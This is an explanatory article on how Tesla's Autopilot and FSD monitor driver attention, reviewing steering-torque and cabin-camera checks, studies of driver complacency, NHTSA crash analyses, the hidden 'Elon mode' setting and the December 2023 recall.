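# How Tesla monitors driver attention: steering-wheel reminders, the cabin camera and "Elon mode"

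## How a Tesla checks that its driver is paying attention

Tesla, the American electric carmaker, sells two systems that steer the car and control its speed while the driver supervises. Because the driver must supervise, the car also has driver monitoring, which uses sensors and software to infer from the driver's behavior whether they are paying attention. Sensors in the steering measure the turning force on the wheel, and since 2021 Tesla has also used a camera above the rear-view mirror to observe the driver. When the car detects too little evidence of attention, the screen shows a reminder, which owners call a "nag". A driver who keeps ignoring reminders can't use the driving system for the rest of the trip.

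### Level 2, Autopilot and FSD

Both Tesla systems are Level 2 on the driving automation scale published by SAE International, an engineering body. At Level 2, the car both steers and controls its speed while a human supervises at all times. Tesla's *Article 39*, an application for European approval of the more capable system, assigns steering and speed to the software and the rest of the driving to the driver. That includes watching for hazards, deciding whether the system suits the road, and immediately taking over all of the driving when needed.

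The level depends on what the manufacturer intends, not on how well the car drives. A car that can cross a city without help is still Level 2 if its maker requires someone to supervise it. Tesla makes this point in the application and describes driver monitoring as a mandatory part of the design.

Autopilot is the basic system. It combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed or a set gap to the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla intends it for multi-lane roads with clear markings. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also makes turns, stops at traffic lights and follows a route through city streets. Tesla long used "Autopilot" for all of these features, including FSD. S&P Global noted in *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* that the company changed that label on the car's screen to "Self-Driving" in April 2026. Here "Autopilot"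 means only the basic system.

### Force on the steering wheel

For years, Tesla checked drivers' attention only by measuring torque on the steering wheel. According to the *Autosteer* chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, the software recognizes hands from slight resistance as the wheel turns, or from a light turn by the driver that is too weak to take over the steering. Some other cars have capacitive sensors that detect touch, but Tesla's sensor measures only force, so a hand that rests on the wheel without pulling on it can go undetected.

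For *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues filmed 14 people who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The researchers were from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Of the reminders that went no further than a silent message, 52% began when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. These reminders weren't necessarily mistakes, because the researchers counted any contact, however loose, as a hand on the wheel, and a driver can hold the wheel while looking at something else.

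The sensor also errs in the other direction, because it cannot detect what is moving the wheel. Torque is at best an indirect sign of attention, and it is easy to produce. Drivers cleared about 3% of the 3,858 reminders with a part of the body other than their hands, such as a knee. They cleared another 14% by rolling one of the small scroll wheels on the steering wheel, which the software accepted as a sign of engagement.

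### What happens when the driver ignores a reminder

If the driver ignores a reminder, the alerts grow more intrusive until the car slows down. Mueller and colleagues recorded four phases of this escalation in their cars.

| Phase | On the screen | Sound | Observed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small icon of gray hands on a wheel, a request for slight turning force, a flashing blue light | None | Up to about 15 seconds |
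| 2 | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | Up to about 10 seconds |
| 3 | Same red icon, light flashing faster still | Two short tones | Runs quickly into phase 4 |
| 4 | Large red hands and a notice that Autosteer is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Phases 3 and 4 together averaged about 9 seconds |

In phase 4 the car slows down and the driver suffers a lockout, which is the loss of the system until the trip ends.

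Carmakers start with a gentle alert because a loud one would annoy people and might startle a driver into swerving or braking hard. But this delays the stronger alerts. At 70 mph a car travels more than a quarter of a mile in 15 seconds of silence, and nearly half a mile before the two tones if both of the first phases run to their limits. The silent message appears on a touchscreen in the middle of the dashboard, where a driver looking down at a phone may well miss it.

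The 15 and 10 seconds are the longest times that Mueller and colleagues observed, not specifications supplied by Tesla. Some sequences moved much faster, and three went directly from the silent message to the continuous tone. The timing varied with the road and what the driver was doing, under rules that carmakers do not disclose. The figures describe how Autopilot behaved with software from 2021 and 2022, before the December 2023 recall.

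### What the cabin camera added

In May 2021 the news site Teslarati reported that buyers of new Model Ys were finding camera-based monitoring switched on. According to Tesla's *Vehicle Safety and Security Features*, every Model 3, Model Y and Cybertruck has the cabin camera, as do Model S and Model X cars from 2021 onward. The 2020 Model 3s in the IIHS and MIT study had one, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor drivers during the study.

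A driver with one hand on the wheel and a phone in the other easily passes a torque check, but the cabin camera can detect the phone. The camera also lets software estimate where the driver is looking, and Tesla describes a neural network that does this using eye gaze, head posture and other inputs. Electrek has also reported that the camera is used for a drowsiness warning, after a hacker found code that counted the driver's yawns and blinks.

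According to Mueller and colleagues, no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, and a vehicle can at best infer engagement from behavior. The software can't distinguish someone who gazes down the road while planning dinner from someone watching the brake lights ahead.

Early results were poor even for behavior a camera can detect. When the American testing organization Consumer Reports tried the system in 2021, its drivers could keep the automation running while they looked away from the road, and also when the camera was covered. That test is out of date, because steering-wheel torque was still the main check at the time and Tesla has since rebuilt FSD's monitoring around the camera.

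Tesla says images and video from the cabin camera stay in the car unless the owner turns on data sharing. According to *Cabin Camera*, another chapter of Tesla's manual, a car with sharing on sends Tesla short clips after a safety-critical event such as a collision, and may also send data to diagnose faults in the camera. On an Irish support page, Tesla states that nobody, including Tesla, has access to the camera's data, which is consistent with the manual only for owners who leave sharing off.

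Tesla may also use the cabin camera to check who is driving. Jadhav (2026), in *Tesla app code shows cabin camera identity check for FSD*, described code in Tesla's phone app for a check that could stop FSD from starting unless the driver's face matches that of an approved driver. The code is a sign that Tesla is considering the feature, but it may never ship.

### How FSD moved from the wheel to the camera

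In 2021, Tesla still required drivers using the beta version of FSD to keep their hands on the wheel, and it suspended the feature after three forced disengagements, according to release notes reproduced in *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension* on the fan site Not a Tesla App.

In 2024, Tesla announced in the notes for software update 2024.9.5 that driver monitoring would now rely primarily on the cabin camera. According to Notebookcheck, the car would go back to requiring torque on the steering wheel if there was no camera, visibility was poor, or the driver wore sunglasses or a low-brimmed hat. According to the notes in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2*, the new method applies specifically to FSD and requires the camera to have a clear view of the driver's eyes and arms. Tesla fixed the problem with sunglasses in September 2024, according to *Tesla FSD attention monitoring system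 also checks for handheld devices* on the fan site Tesla Oracle.

Tesla changed its written rule later than its software. An April 2025 copy of Tesla's US manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, still required FSD drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, although the camera had become the main check about a year earlier and the car no longer consistently enforced the rule.

Tesla says it monitors drivers primarily with the camera, but it still uses steering-wheel torque too. According to Tesla's European application, FSD made 513 million lane changes in North America between October and early December 2025. In about 13 million of them, the driver had received a warning in the previous seven seconds. Only about 3 million of those cases involved a request to look at the road. In the other three-quarters, the only warning was a request to put hands on the wheel.

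Tesla has also changed the sensitivity of the camera check. In 2025, version 13.2.9 became more tolerant of brief glances away from the road. The release notes omitted the change, but Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's Autopilot software, confirmed it and called it "much needed", according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*. For version 14.3.3, in spring 2026, the notes copied in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.7* list better tracking of eye gaze, better handling of eyewear and more accuracy in changing light. Owners whose impressions the Miami Herald collected found the same version more relaxed, which is compatible with the notes because a more accurate tracker can still have a more lenient limit.

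### The rules in late 2026

Tesla's English-language manual for Mexico requires drivers using Autopilot to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The car periodically displays a message asking the driver to apply slight turning force to the wheel. If it detects no hands, the touchscreen flashes and eventually chimes. In cars with a cabin camera, the software may use it to check where the driver's hands are. Tesla also forbids using handheld devices. A driver who repeatedly ignores the prompts loses Autosteer for the rest of the drive. If the driver still doesn't steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop.

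FSD has looser rules about hands. Tesla's current US manual for the Model S, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, requires drivers to watch the road and be ready to take over, but no longer contains a general instruction to hold the wheel. The hands-on rule remains for the Model S of 2012 to 2020, which is not on Tesla's list of cars with a cabin camera, according to an August 2026 copy of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* for those cars.

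Three things set off a reminder under FSD:

- The driver repeatedly looks away from the road. The warning clears once the driver looks back. Tesla gives no number of seconds for an acceptable glance.
- The camera detects a handheld device. Tesla's ban on these stands in the manual even though its chief executive, Elon Musk, told a user in December 2025 that texting was possible depending on the surrounding traffic, as Fortune (2025) reported.
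- The camera lacks a clear view of the driver's hands and arms. The screen then periodically asks for slight force on the wheel, as in the older system.

Tesla also says that drivers cannot switch the monitoring off, and that using a device to defeat it may lead to a permanent ban from the feature. Drivers who keep ignoring the reminders are locked out, as they are under Autopilot. Editions of the manual differ on what the car then does, which matters if it is in the fast lane of a highway. According to the US text for the Model S, the car slows to a complete stop. According to Tesla's more recently worded *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* for Puerto Rico, it "safely pulls over".

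Each lockout counts as a strike, which Tesla calls a "strikeout", and Autosteer and FSD share one count. Five strikes suspend both for a week, though adaptive cruise control and the active safety features keep working. Tesla counts strikes per car, so one member of a household can use up another's allowance. Taking over from the system voluntarily does not count as a strike, which is sensible because a penalty would discourage the interventions that Level 2 systems depend on.

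A strike expires after three and a half days if no other follows in that time. Read literally, this rule suspends a driver only if the five strikes come with no gap longer than three and a half days, so a driver who was locked out once every four days for ignoring warnings would never lose access for longer than the trip.

It is less clear whether the rules also depend on how fast the driver lets the car go. FSD offers five speed profiles, from Sloth, which keeps to the speed limit or below, through Chill, Standard and Hurry to Mad Max. In a June 2026 road test of version 14.3.3, a writer for Teslarati found the monitoring lenient in Standard, stricter in Hurry and strictest in Mad Max, where adjusting the music or navigation was more likely to bring a warning. Stricter monitoring at higher speeds would make sense, because the driver has less time to recover from a lapse. But the evidence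 comes from one site's drives with one software version, and Tesla describes the profiles only in terms of speed and lane changes. The test also predates version 15, which reached early-access users in November 2026, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*.

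## What studies of drivers and crash files show about attention

Tesla's reminders and lockouts address a problem much older than Tesla, which is that people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. When people come to rely on an automated system and check it less, researchers call this automation complacency. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, attribute it to consistently reliable performance, which over time convinces drivers that they can safely look away.

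In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a job leaves the human operator to watch for rare faults, which people do poorly. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023) reports that when aircraft first got autopilots, some specialists asked whether computers should monitor the pilots instead. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, mostly when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not eliminate it.

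### Why a reliable system is hard to supervise

Suppose a driving system makes one serious mistake every 1,000 miles. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month sees about one mistake a month, which gives them a recent reason to keep watching. If the system improves to one mistake every 10,000 miles, the same driver goes ten months on average between mistakes, and glancing at a phone during that time has no bad consequences.

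Drivers may pay less attention to a more reliable system without crashing more. Suppose one system makes a mistake every 1,000 miles and another makes one every 10,000. A driver who misses 5% of the first system's mistakes misses one every 20,000 miles. With the second system, the driver would have to miss half of the mistakes to reach the same rate. Most research on Tesla drivers measures only attention, so it isn't enough to show that they crash more.

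In April 2016 Joshua Brown posted a video in which he credited Autopilot with saving him from a collision with a truck and said he hadn't been looking in that direction. He died soon afterwards when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a truck turning across its path. Undark's *The Real Flaw in Tesla's Autopilot* (2016) suggested that the system's earlier successes might have lulled him. Musk has also blamed complacency for serious Autopilot crashes, which he said almost always involve experienced users.

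### A month with Autopilot

The most detailed evidence on reminders comes from a month-long study by Mueller and colleagues of 14 drivers, all new to this kind of system. After half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road, the drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot. In the table, first-phase reminders ended at the silent message, and escalated reminders went further. The rates are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between drivers, and the lockout figures are counts.

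| Week | First-phase reminders per 1,000 miles | Miles per first-phase reminder | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1 |

By the fourth week, drivers were getting a silent reminder about every three minutes at 60 mph. The rise in reminders suggests worse behavior and the drop in escalations suggests better behavior, but both trends make sense if the drivers were learning the timing. A driver who knows that the first message is silent and that the tone comes several seconds later can let go of the wheel, wait for the message, nudge the wheel and let go again, which produces many short reminders and few long ones.

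The footage supports this explanation. Across all reminders, the share that began with a hand on the wheel fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth. Combined with the rates in the table, those shares imply that reminders with both hands off the wheel rose from roughly 50 to roughly 190 per 1,000 miles. In both the first and last weeks, drivers with both hands off took just under three seconds to put one back, but by the last week they let go again about a second sooner after the reminder ended. In the period around first-phase reminders, the share of time drivers spent looking off the road rose by nine percentage points, as did the share they spent on things like phones and food.

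The reminder is meant to restore attention, but it also made drivers look at the touchscreen. Their eyes were on the road or mirrors 77% of the time before a first-phase reminder and 56% of the time during it. The effect was brief, since these reminders lasted about three seconds on average.

One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, and three others had the other four. The fall from nine lockouts to one therefore largely reflects that one driver learning to respond faster. Two drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on within about two seconds of losing it. In eight of the nine lockouts where the film showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was on the wheel when the sequence began, so hand contact was a poor guide to whether these drivers would respond.

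Mueller and her colleagues concluded that reminders and lockouts do change behavior. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, put more emphasis on what drivers learn, saying that they will nudge the wheel if a system teaches them that this counts as paying attention. These views are compatible, because drivers got better at passing the system's attention checks, but that doesn't mean they got better at watching the road.

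The sample of 14 people is small, and the estimated fall in escalated reminders could plausibly be anything from 23% to 83%. The participants were getting used to a new car and a new system at the same time. The researchers analyzed behavior only during reminders and the ten seconds before and after them, and they couldn't tell where the driver was looking in about a third of the first-phase reminders. They also didn't compare the system with driving by hand.

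### The same pattern in Volvos

Two IIHS and MIT studies looked at drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist, another Level 2 system. For the first, researchers followed ten drivers of the Volvo S90 for a month. By the end, the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). IIHS revised the numbers after finding errors in how it had coded the video. The second ratio could be so large simply because drivers rarely took both hands off the wheel at the start.

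The second study had 29 drivers in three groups, each with a different version of the Volvo software. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reported that all three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third had updated attention reminders but was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. This doesn't show that the update failed, because the researchers had recruited frequent highway drivers for that group. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the paper on this study, suggests that so much driving where the system works well may have made them comfortable with it sooner.

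### Where drivers look

Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) analyzed glances before and after 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in ordinary highway driving (*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*). With Autopilot on, 22% of glances down or toward the center of the dashboard lasted more than two seconds, and drivers did not make up for long glances away with longer looks at the road. Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022) put the increase in the share of these long glances over manual driving at 425%, which implies about 4% without Autopilot (*How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*). Other researchers have linked glances of more than two seconds to a higher risk of crashing. At 70 mph, a car covers about 205 feet in two seconds.

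The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because the manual driving came just after the driver had taken over, when people have good reason to watch the road. But Ebel and colleagues found a similar effect in Mercedes test cars after excluding periods of touchscreen use in which the driver switched modes. The odds of a glance at the touchscreen lasting more than two seconds were 3.6 times as high with a Level 2 system as in manual driving. Most of the 10,139 periods of touchscreen use came from manual driving and only 714 from Level 2 driving, and the drivers were testing cars or worked for the company.

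Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) explain in their review, *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, that a driver can also look straight at a motorcycle and fail to notice it.

### The study that found drivers vigilant

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman et al., 2019) reached a much more favorable conclusion. The MIT researchers reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. They judged that the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time in every one. According to a summary on Slashdot, drivers anticipated the problem in about 91% of cases.

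This is evidence against the idea that Autopilot drivers generally stop supervising, and it fits what drivers say. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) found that Tesla users often switch the system off because they expect it to fail.

However, the researchers looked for tricky situations only where Autopilot had disengaged. If a driver never noticed a danger and got lucky, Autopilot stayed on and the case never entered the sample. The data also contained no crashes, as Edward Niedermeyer noted in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. Niedermeyer, who acknowledged that a personal dispute with Fridman might bias him, also objected that the project recruited Tesla owners partly through fan forums, whose members might drive more carefully when filmed.

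By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero misses in 8,729 cases is consistent with a true miss rate as high as about one in 2,900. That would be an impressive record for one person, but drivers across a large fleet would still miss many hazards.

The glance studies and the vigilance study may both be right, because drivers could look away more often but choose quiet moments to do it, and look up when traffic gets complicated. This would work well until a hazard appeared without warning on an easy stretch of road. Fridman and his colleagues suggested that Autopilot's flaws might help keep its users alert. If so, their result would weaken as the software improved.

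### What Tesla drivers report

In 2022, Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla users, most of whom had both Autopilot and the beta version of FSD. When discussing Autopilot, 46 described taking their eyes off the road or the risk of doing so, 21 described driving hands-free for longer than the system allows, and 15 described letting their minds wander or nodding off. One claimed to have gone 44 miles without looking up. Another kept a tungsten bar strapped to the wheel to trigger the torque sensor.

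The researchers found no such complacency among drivers using FSD Beta, which made so many mistakes that they could not relax. One driver counted 43 disengagements in an 11-mile round trip, and others compared using the system to babysitting.

The complacency theory predicts this contrast, but reliability wasn't the only difference between the two systems. FSD Beta was driving on city streets, the interviewees had used it for an average of eight months, compared with 27 for Autopilot, and Tesla had warned them by email not to become complacent. The interviewees also came from online Tesla communities, and 91% were men, so their answers show that these behaviors happen but can't establish how common they are. Forty-seven of the interviewees said Autopilot made them more aware of the traffic around them, but self-reports can't test whether it did.

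### What is missing for camera-monitored FSD

FSD was error-prone at the time of those interviews, but *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports that it now completes most trips without any intervention. Drivers may therefore have become complacent with FSD, as they typically were with Autopilot, although the cabin camera may limit this.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no independent on-road study of attention under camera-monitored FSD. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 users of FSD (Supervised), many of them very heavy users, but the limits of interviews described earlier apply here too.

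In its European application, Tesla reports 67% fewer signs of driver fatigue on highways with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. But Tesla says its fleet data don't control for time of day, which is a serious omission in a comparison of tired drivers. Tesla also cites the low share of lane changes that followed a warning as a sign of high attentiveness. Warnings record only the lapses that the software caught, so a camera that missed half of all lapses would make drivers look more attentive.

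Drivers may also learn to satisfy a camera, just as they learned to satisfy the torque sensor. Pnina Gershon, one of the researchers on the Autopilot reminder study, has warned of "check behaviors", according to an April 2026 article from the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics. In these, drivers glance at the road just long enough to prevent an alert, without really paying attention again.

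*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers takeovers by 364 drivers using carmakers' own systems or openpilot, a separate driver-assistance system. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to hit at their current closing speed, fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the low point came an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch. These results show that a takeover doesn't make the car safe immediately, since a driver who looks up late still needs time to brake. The released data don't include where drivers were looking.

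### What the crash files add

Serious crashes are too rare for researchers to learn much about them from studies of a few dozen drivers. The main source on these crashes is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows.

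| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 |
| Loss of grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| Cause unclear | 131 |
| Driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |
| Unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 |
| FSD Beta in use | 75 |
| Other | 37 |

The total of 956 crashes is often misleading on its own. NHTSA excluded 377 of them from its main categories because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear, or Autopilot wasn't fully on or was unrelated to the crash.

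The 211 frontal crashes provide the most evidence about attention. Thirteen of them killed a total of 14 people. For 109 of the 211, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 with ten seconds or more, and for less than two seconds in only eight. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 500 feet in five seconds.

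NHTSA could also determine how the driver reacted in 135 crashes. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of these crashes, and steered that late or not at all in 78%. In July 2023, for instance, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, much as Brown's car had seven years earlier. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

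These drivers crashed while meeting the driver-engagement requirements of Tesla's old monitoring system, which is the most damaging finding about that system.

Drivers could also switch Autosteer off by accident if they turned the wheel too hard, while cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA examined in detail 55 of the crashes that followed these accidental switch-offs, and 43 happened within five seconds of the override. Some drivers interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues had complained that they had to apply force to the wheel to answer a reminder, but too much force turned Autosteer off. NHTSA doesn't say how many of the crashes began with a driver responding to a reminder.

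The 82% is not a reliable measure of how inattentive Autopilot drivers are. An attentive driver who brakes in time leaves no crash to investigate, so late reactions would be common in the files even if inattention were rare. NHTSA gives no matching figure for manually driven cars, whose drivers also crash because they look away. Investigators worked from video and vehicle data for 446 of the crashes, but for the other 510 they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions and whatever recordings it supplied.

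The crash files can't be used to calculate a crash rate. Tesla mostly learns of a crash when an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. Tesla may not learn of even a severe crash if the car's antenna is damaged or there is no cell coverage. Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA questioned depend mainly on customers to report crashes, so Tesla's higher counts may partly reflect better reporting. When NHTSA found a safety defect, before Tesla's December 2023 recall, it therefore relied heavily on the details of individual crashes rather than on a simple comparison of rates. Those details included how long the hazard had been visible and what the driver did about it.

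## "Elon mode", the 2023 federal order and the recall that followed

On New Year's Eve 2022, while NHTSA was still reviewing these crashes, a fan wrote on Twitter that anyone with more than 10,000 miles of FSD testing should be able to turn off the reminders, or "steering wheel nag". Musk replied, "Agreed, update coming in Jan."

NHTSA asked Tesla for more information and tied its questions to the defect investigation already under way, Shepardson (2023) reported for Reuters. Jake Fisher, who runs car testing at Consumer Reports, couldn't tell whether Musk had agreed to stop checking these drivers or to check them with the cabin camera instead of the wheel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Feds reviewing Elon Musk tweet about disabling Tesla driver monitoring* (2023).

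Fisher thought that disabling the monitoring would endanger other road users, who had never agreed to take part in Tesla's experiment. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that Tesla would contradict its own manual, which told drivers to hold the wheel. But he saw no great safety risk in dropping the reminders, because he considered the existing monitoring badly flawed. He may have understated the risk, because a torque check does eventually sound an alarm if a driver falls asleep and lets go of the wheel.

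Tesla had not released the update by the end of January. *Hacker claims to have uncovered Tesla's 'Elon Mode'* (Taylor, 2023) reports that Musk later said Tesla was "gradually reducing" the reminders in line with safety requirements. Tesla made a larger change in 2024, when it made the camera the main check on driver attention in FSD.

### The hidden setting

In June 2023 a software researcher known as green (@greentheonly) reported finding a setting in a Tesla that removes the steering-wheel reminders. Green had a reputation for finding new features before Tesla released them. According to the post, which appears in Tesla North's *Federal Regulators Probe Tesla’s ‘Elon Mode’ Amid Safety Concerns* (2023), the setting also changed some other behavior and could be controlled remotely. It was "not user facing", so owners would not find it in the car's menus.

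Elon mode was a setting in Tesla's own software. Many reports called green a hacker, but green didn't write the mode and only reached it, using a level of access to the car's computer that ordinary owners don't have. *Tesla Could Be Fined Daily Over Autopilot's Secret Nag-Free 'Elon Mode'* (Stumpf, 2023) compared the mode to the Autopilot Buddy, a weight that NHTSA declared unsafe in 2018, because both stop the car from reminding the driver. The weight did this by imitating a hand on the steering wheel, while Elon mode turned off the reminders in the software.

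Green also invented the nickname. Tesla's internal name suggested that the mode was for testing by executives, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot’s ‘Elon Mode’ is not really called that* (2023). Green guessed that Musk used it to try out new versions of the software.

Green reported driving almost 600 miles in the mode, using a 2023 version of FSD Beta. The car failed to overtake slower vehicles, changed lanes unnecessarily and handled potholes and debris badly, so it still needed an attentive driver. According to CarExpert, the test car was a 2020 Model X without a cabin camera, so it had no other way to monitor the driver once the mode removed the torque reminders. Green's drives therefore don't show whether the mode also turned off camera warnings in cars that have a camera.

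These drives also couldn't show how common the setting was. Green told CNBC that only someone with access to Tesla's databases could know how many cars had it. Stumpf noted that the test car appeared to have once belonged to Tesla. A setting left over in a former company car would not prove that customers' cars had it. Fung reported in *Washington investigates Tesla's 'Elon Mode' autopilot* that CNN could not independently verify green's claims or identity.

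Some people also speculated that Tesla had given the mode to favored customers. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot’s ‘Elon Mode’ draws attention from regulators* noted that a prominent Tesla fan, in his FSD videos, seemed to get fewer reminders than most drivers. This is weak evidence, since a driver can also avoid reminders by keeping a slight pull on the wheel.

### The special order of July 2023

On July 26, 2023, NHTSA sent Tesla a special order, which is a legally binding demand for information. NHTSA did not order Tesla to remove the setting and had not found it to be a safety defect.

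The order was part of NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, which began in August 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage of investigation. One stated aim of that stage was to assess how Tesla monitors and enforces drivers' engagement, so a setting that switched off the reminders was relevant.

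NHTSA (2023) had sent Tesla a letter on July 3, three weeks before the order, asking it to update its answers to three earlier requests. The special order was more serious. NHTSA's acting chief counsel, John Donaldson, issued it under the federal vehicle safety law, and a responsible Tesla officer had to sign the answer under oath by August 25.

Donaldson (2023) threatened Tesla with fines of up to $26,315 a day for a late or incomplete answer, with a maximum of about $131.6 million. At the daily rate, a year without an answer would have cost about $9.6 million, which is not much for a company of Tesla's size. The stronger threats were that the Justice Department could sue to compel an answer, and that falsifying or withholding information could bring up to 15 years in prison.

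The order contained ten requests.

| Subject | Requests | What NHTSA wanted from Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| How many cars | 1 | When the setting reached engineering cars and consumer cars, how many of each contained it, and in how many it was on |
| Activation | 2, 3 | How to turn the setting on, and how to return a car to normal |
| What changed | 4, 5 | How long the car would go without a reminder, which warnings remained, and any other changes to how Autopilot worked |
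| Why consumer cars had it | 6, 8 | Tesla's reasons, how it chose eligible cars or owners, and any plans to enable the setting in consumer cars |
| Testing and crashes | 7, 9, 10 | Instructions to test drivers, lessons from the driving, and reports of crashes and near misses |

The first request distinguishes cars that merely contained the setting from cars in which it was on. If a million cars contained it but nobody could turn it on, the risk would be small and would depend mostly on Tesla's security. If Tesla had turned it on for even a few hundred customers, those drivers would have been exempt from the main check on their attention.

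### What NHTSA alleged and what stayed secret

In the letter that came with the order, Donaldson stated as fact that Tesla had introduced a setting that let drivers go for extended periods without being asked to apply torque to the steering wheel. He was concerned that consumer cars had the setting and that, after the publicity, more drivers might try to activate it. The order itself was more tentative, describing access only as something that "may be possible for vehicle owners". Donaldson didn't allege that any customer had used the setting or that it had caused a crash.

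Some reporters went further. In *Tesla ordered to disclose how many cars have been issued an Autopilot*, Krisher (2023) wrote for the Associated Press that Tesla was allowing some drivers to keep their hands off the wheel for extended periods. That may have been true, but neither green's test nor the order establishes it.

Tesla responded on the deadline. It requested confidential treatment of the entire response, so no public version is available, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Special Order sent to Tesla* (2023). Fung reported that NHTSA granted the request.

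As a result, almost everything the public knows about Elon mode comes from one anonymous researcher's drives in one car. The confidential file contains Tesla's answers about how many cars had the setting, who could use it, why it existed and whether anyone crashed with it on. Nobody has publicly confirmed that Tesla has removed the setting.

### The December 2023 recall

There is no public evidence that Elon mode caused the recall, which came less than four months after Tesla's answer. Neither Tesla's recall report nor NHTSA's closing summary of the investigation mentions the setting. Both concern the ordinary version of Autopilot, with its reminders working as Tesla designed them.

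NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings between October 16 and December 4, 2023. On December 5 Tesla decided to carry out a recall, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), which it filed a week later. Recall 23V838 covered 2,031,220 cars, including every Model X, Model 3 and Model Y with Autosteer built through December 7, 2023.

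Tesla described the defect cautiously, writing that in certain circumstances the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". These controls are the alerts, checks and restrictions meant to keep the driver engaged. In Tesla's account, drivers create the danger by misusing the feature, and the software may do too little to stop them.

NHTSA put more of the responsibility on the design. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), it wrote that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" was not appropriate for a system that let the car do so much. It argued that misuse was foreseeable because Autopilot's abilities and ease of use made drivers confident, and its attention checks did not keep that confidence within bounds. NHTSA also wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion", although Tesla had declined in its report to agree with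 that analysis.

Tesla sent the remedy as an over-the-air software update, starting with cars that had a cabin camera and one of the two newer generations of Autopilot computer, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*. By the end of 2025, the update had reached 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure measures only how many cars received the update.

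The remedy had five parts, which appear in a later letter to Tesla, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't realize that Autosteer has switched off | An option to start Autopilot with one pull of the control stalk instead of two. With this option on, accidentally overriding the steering also switches off cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
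| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention requirements as the car approaches traffic controls, such as lights |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
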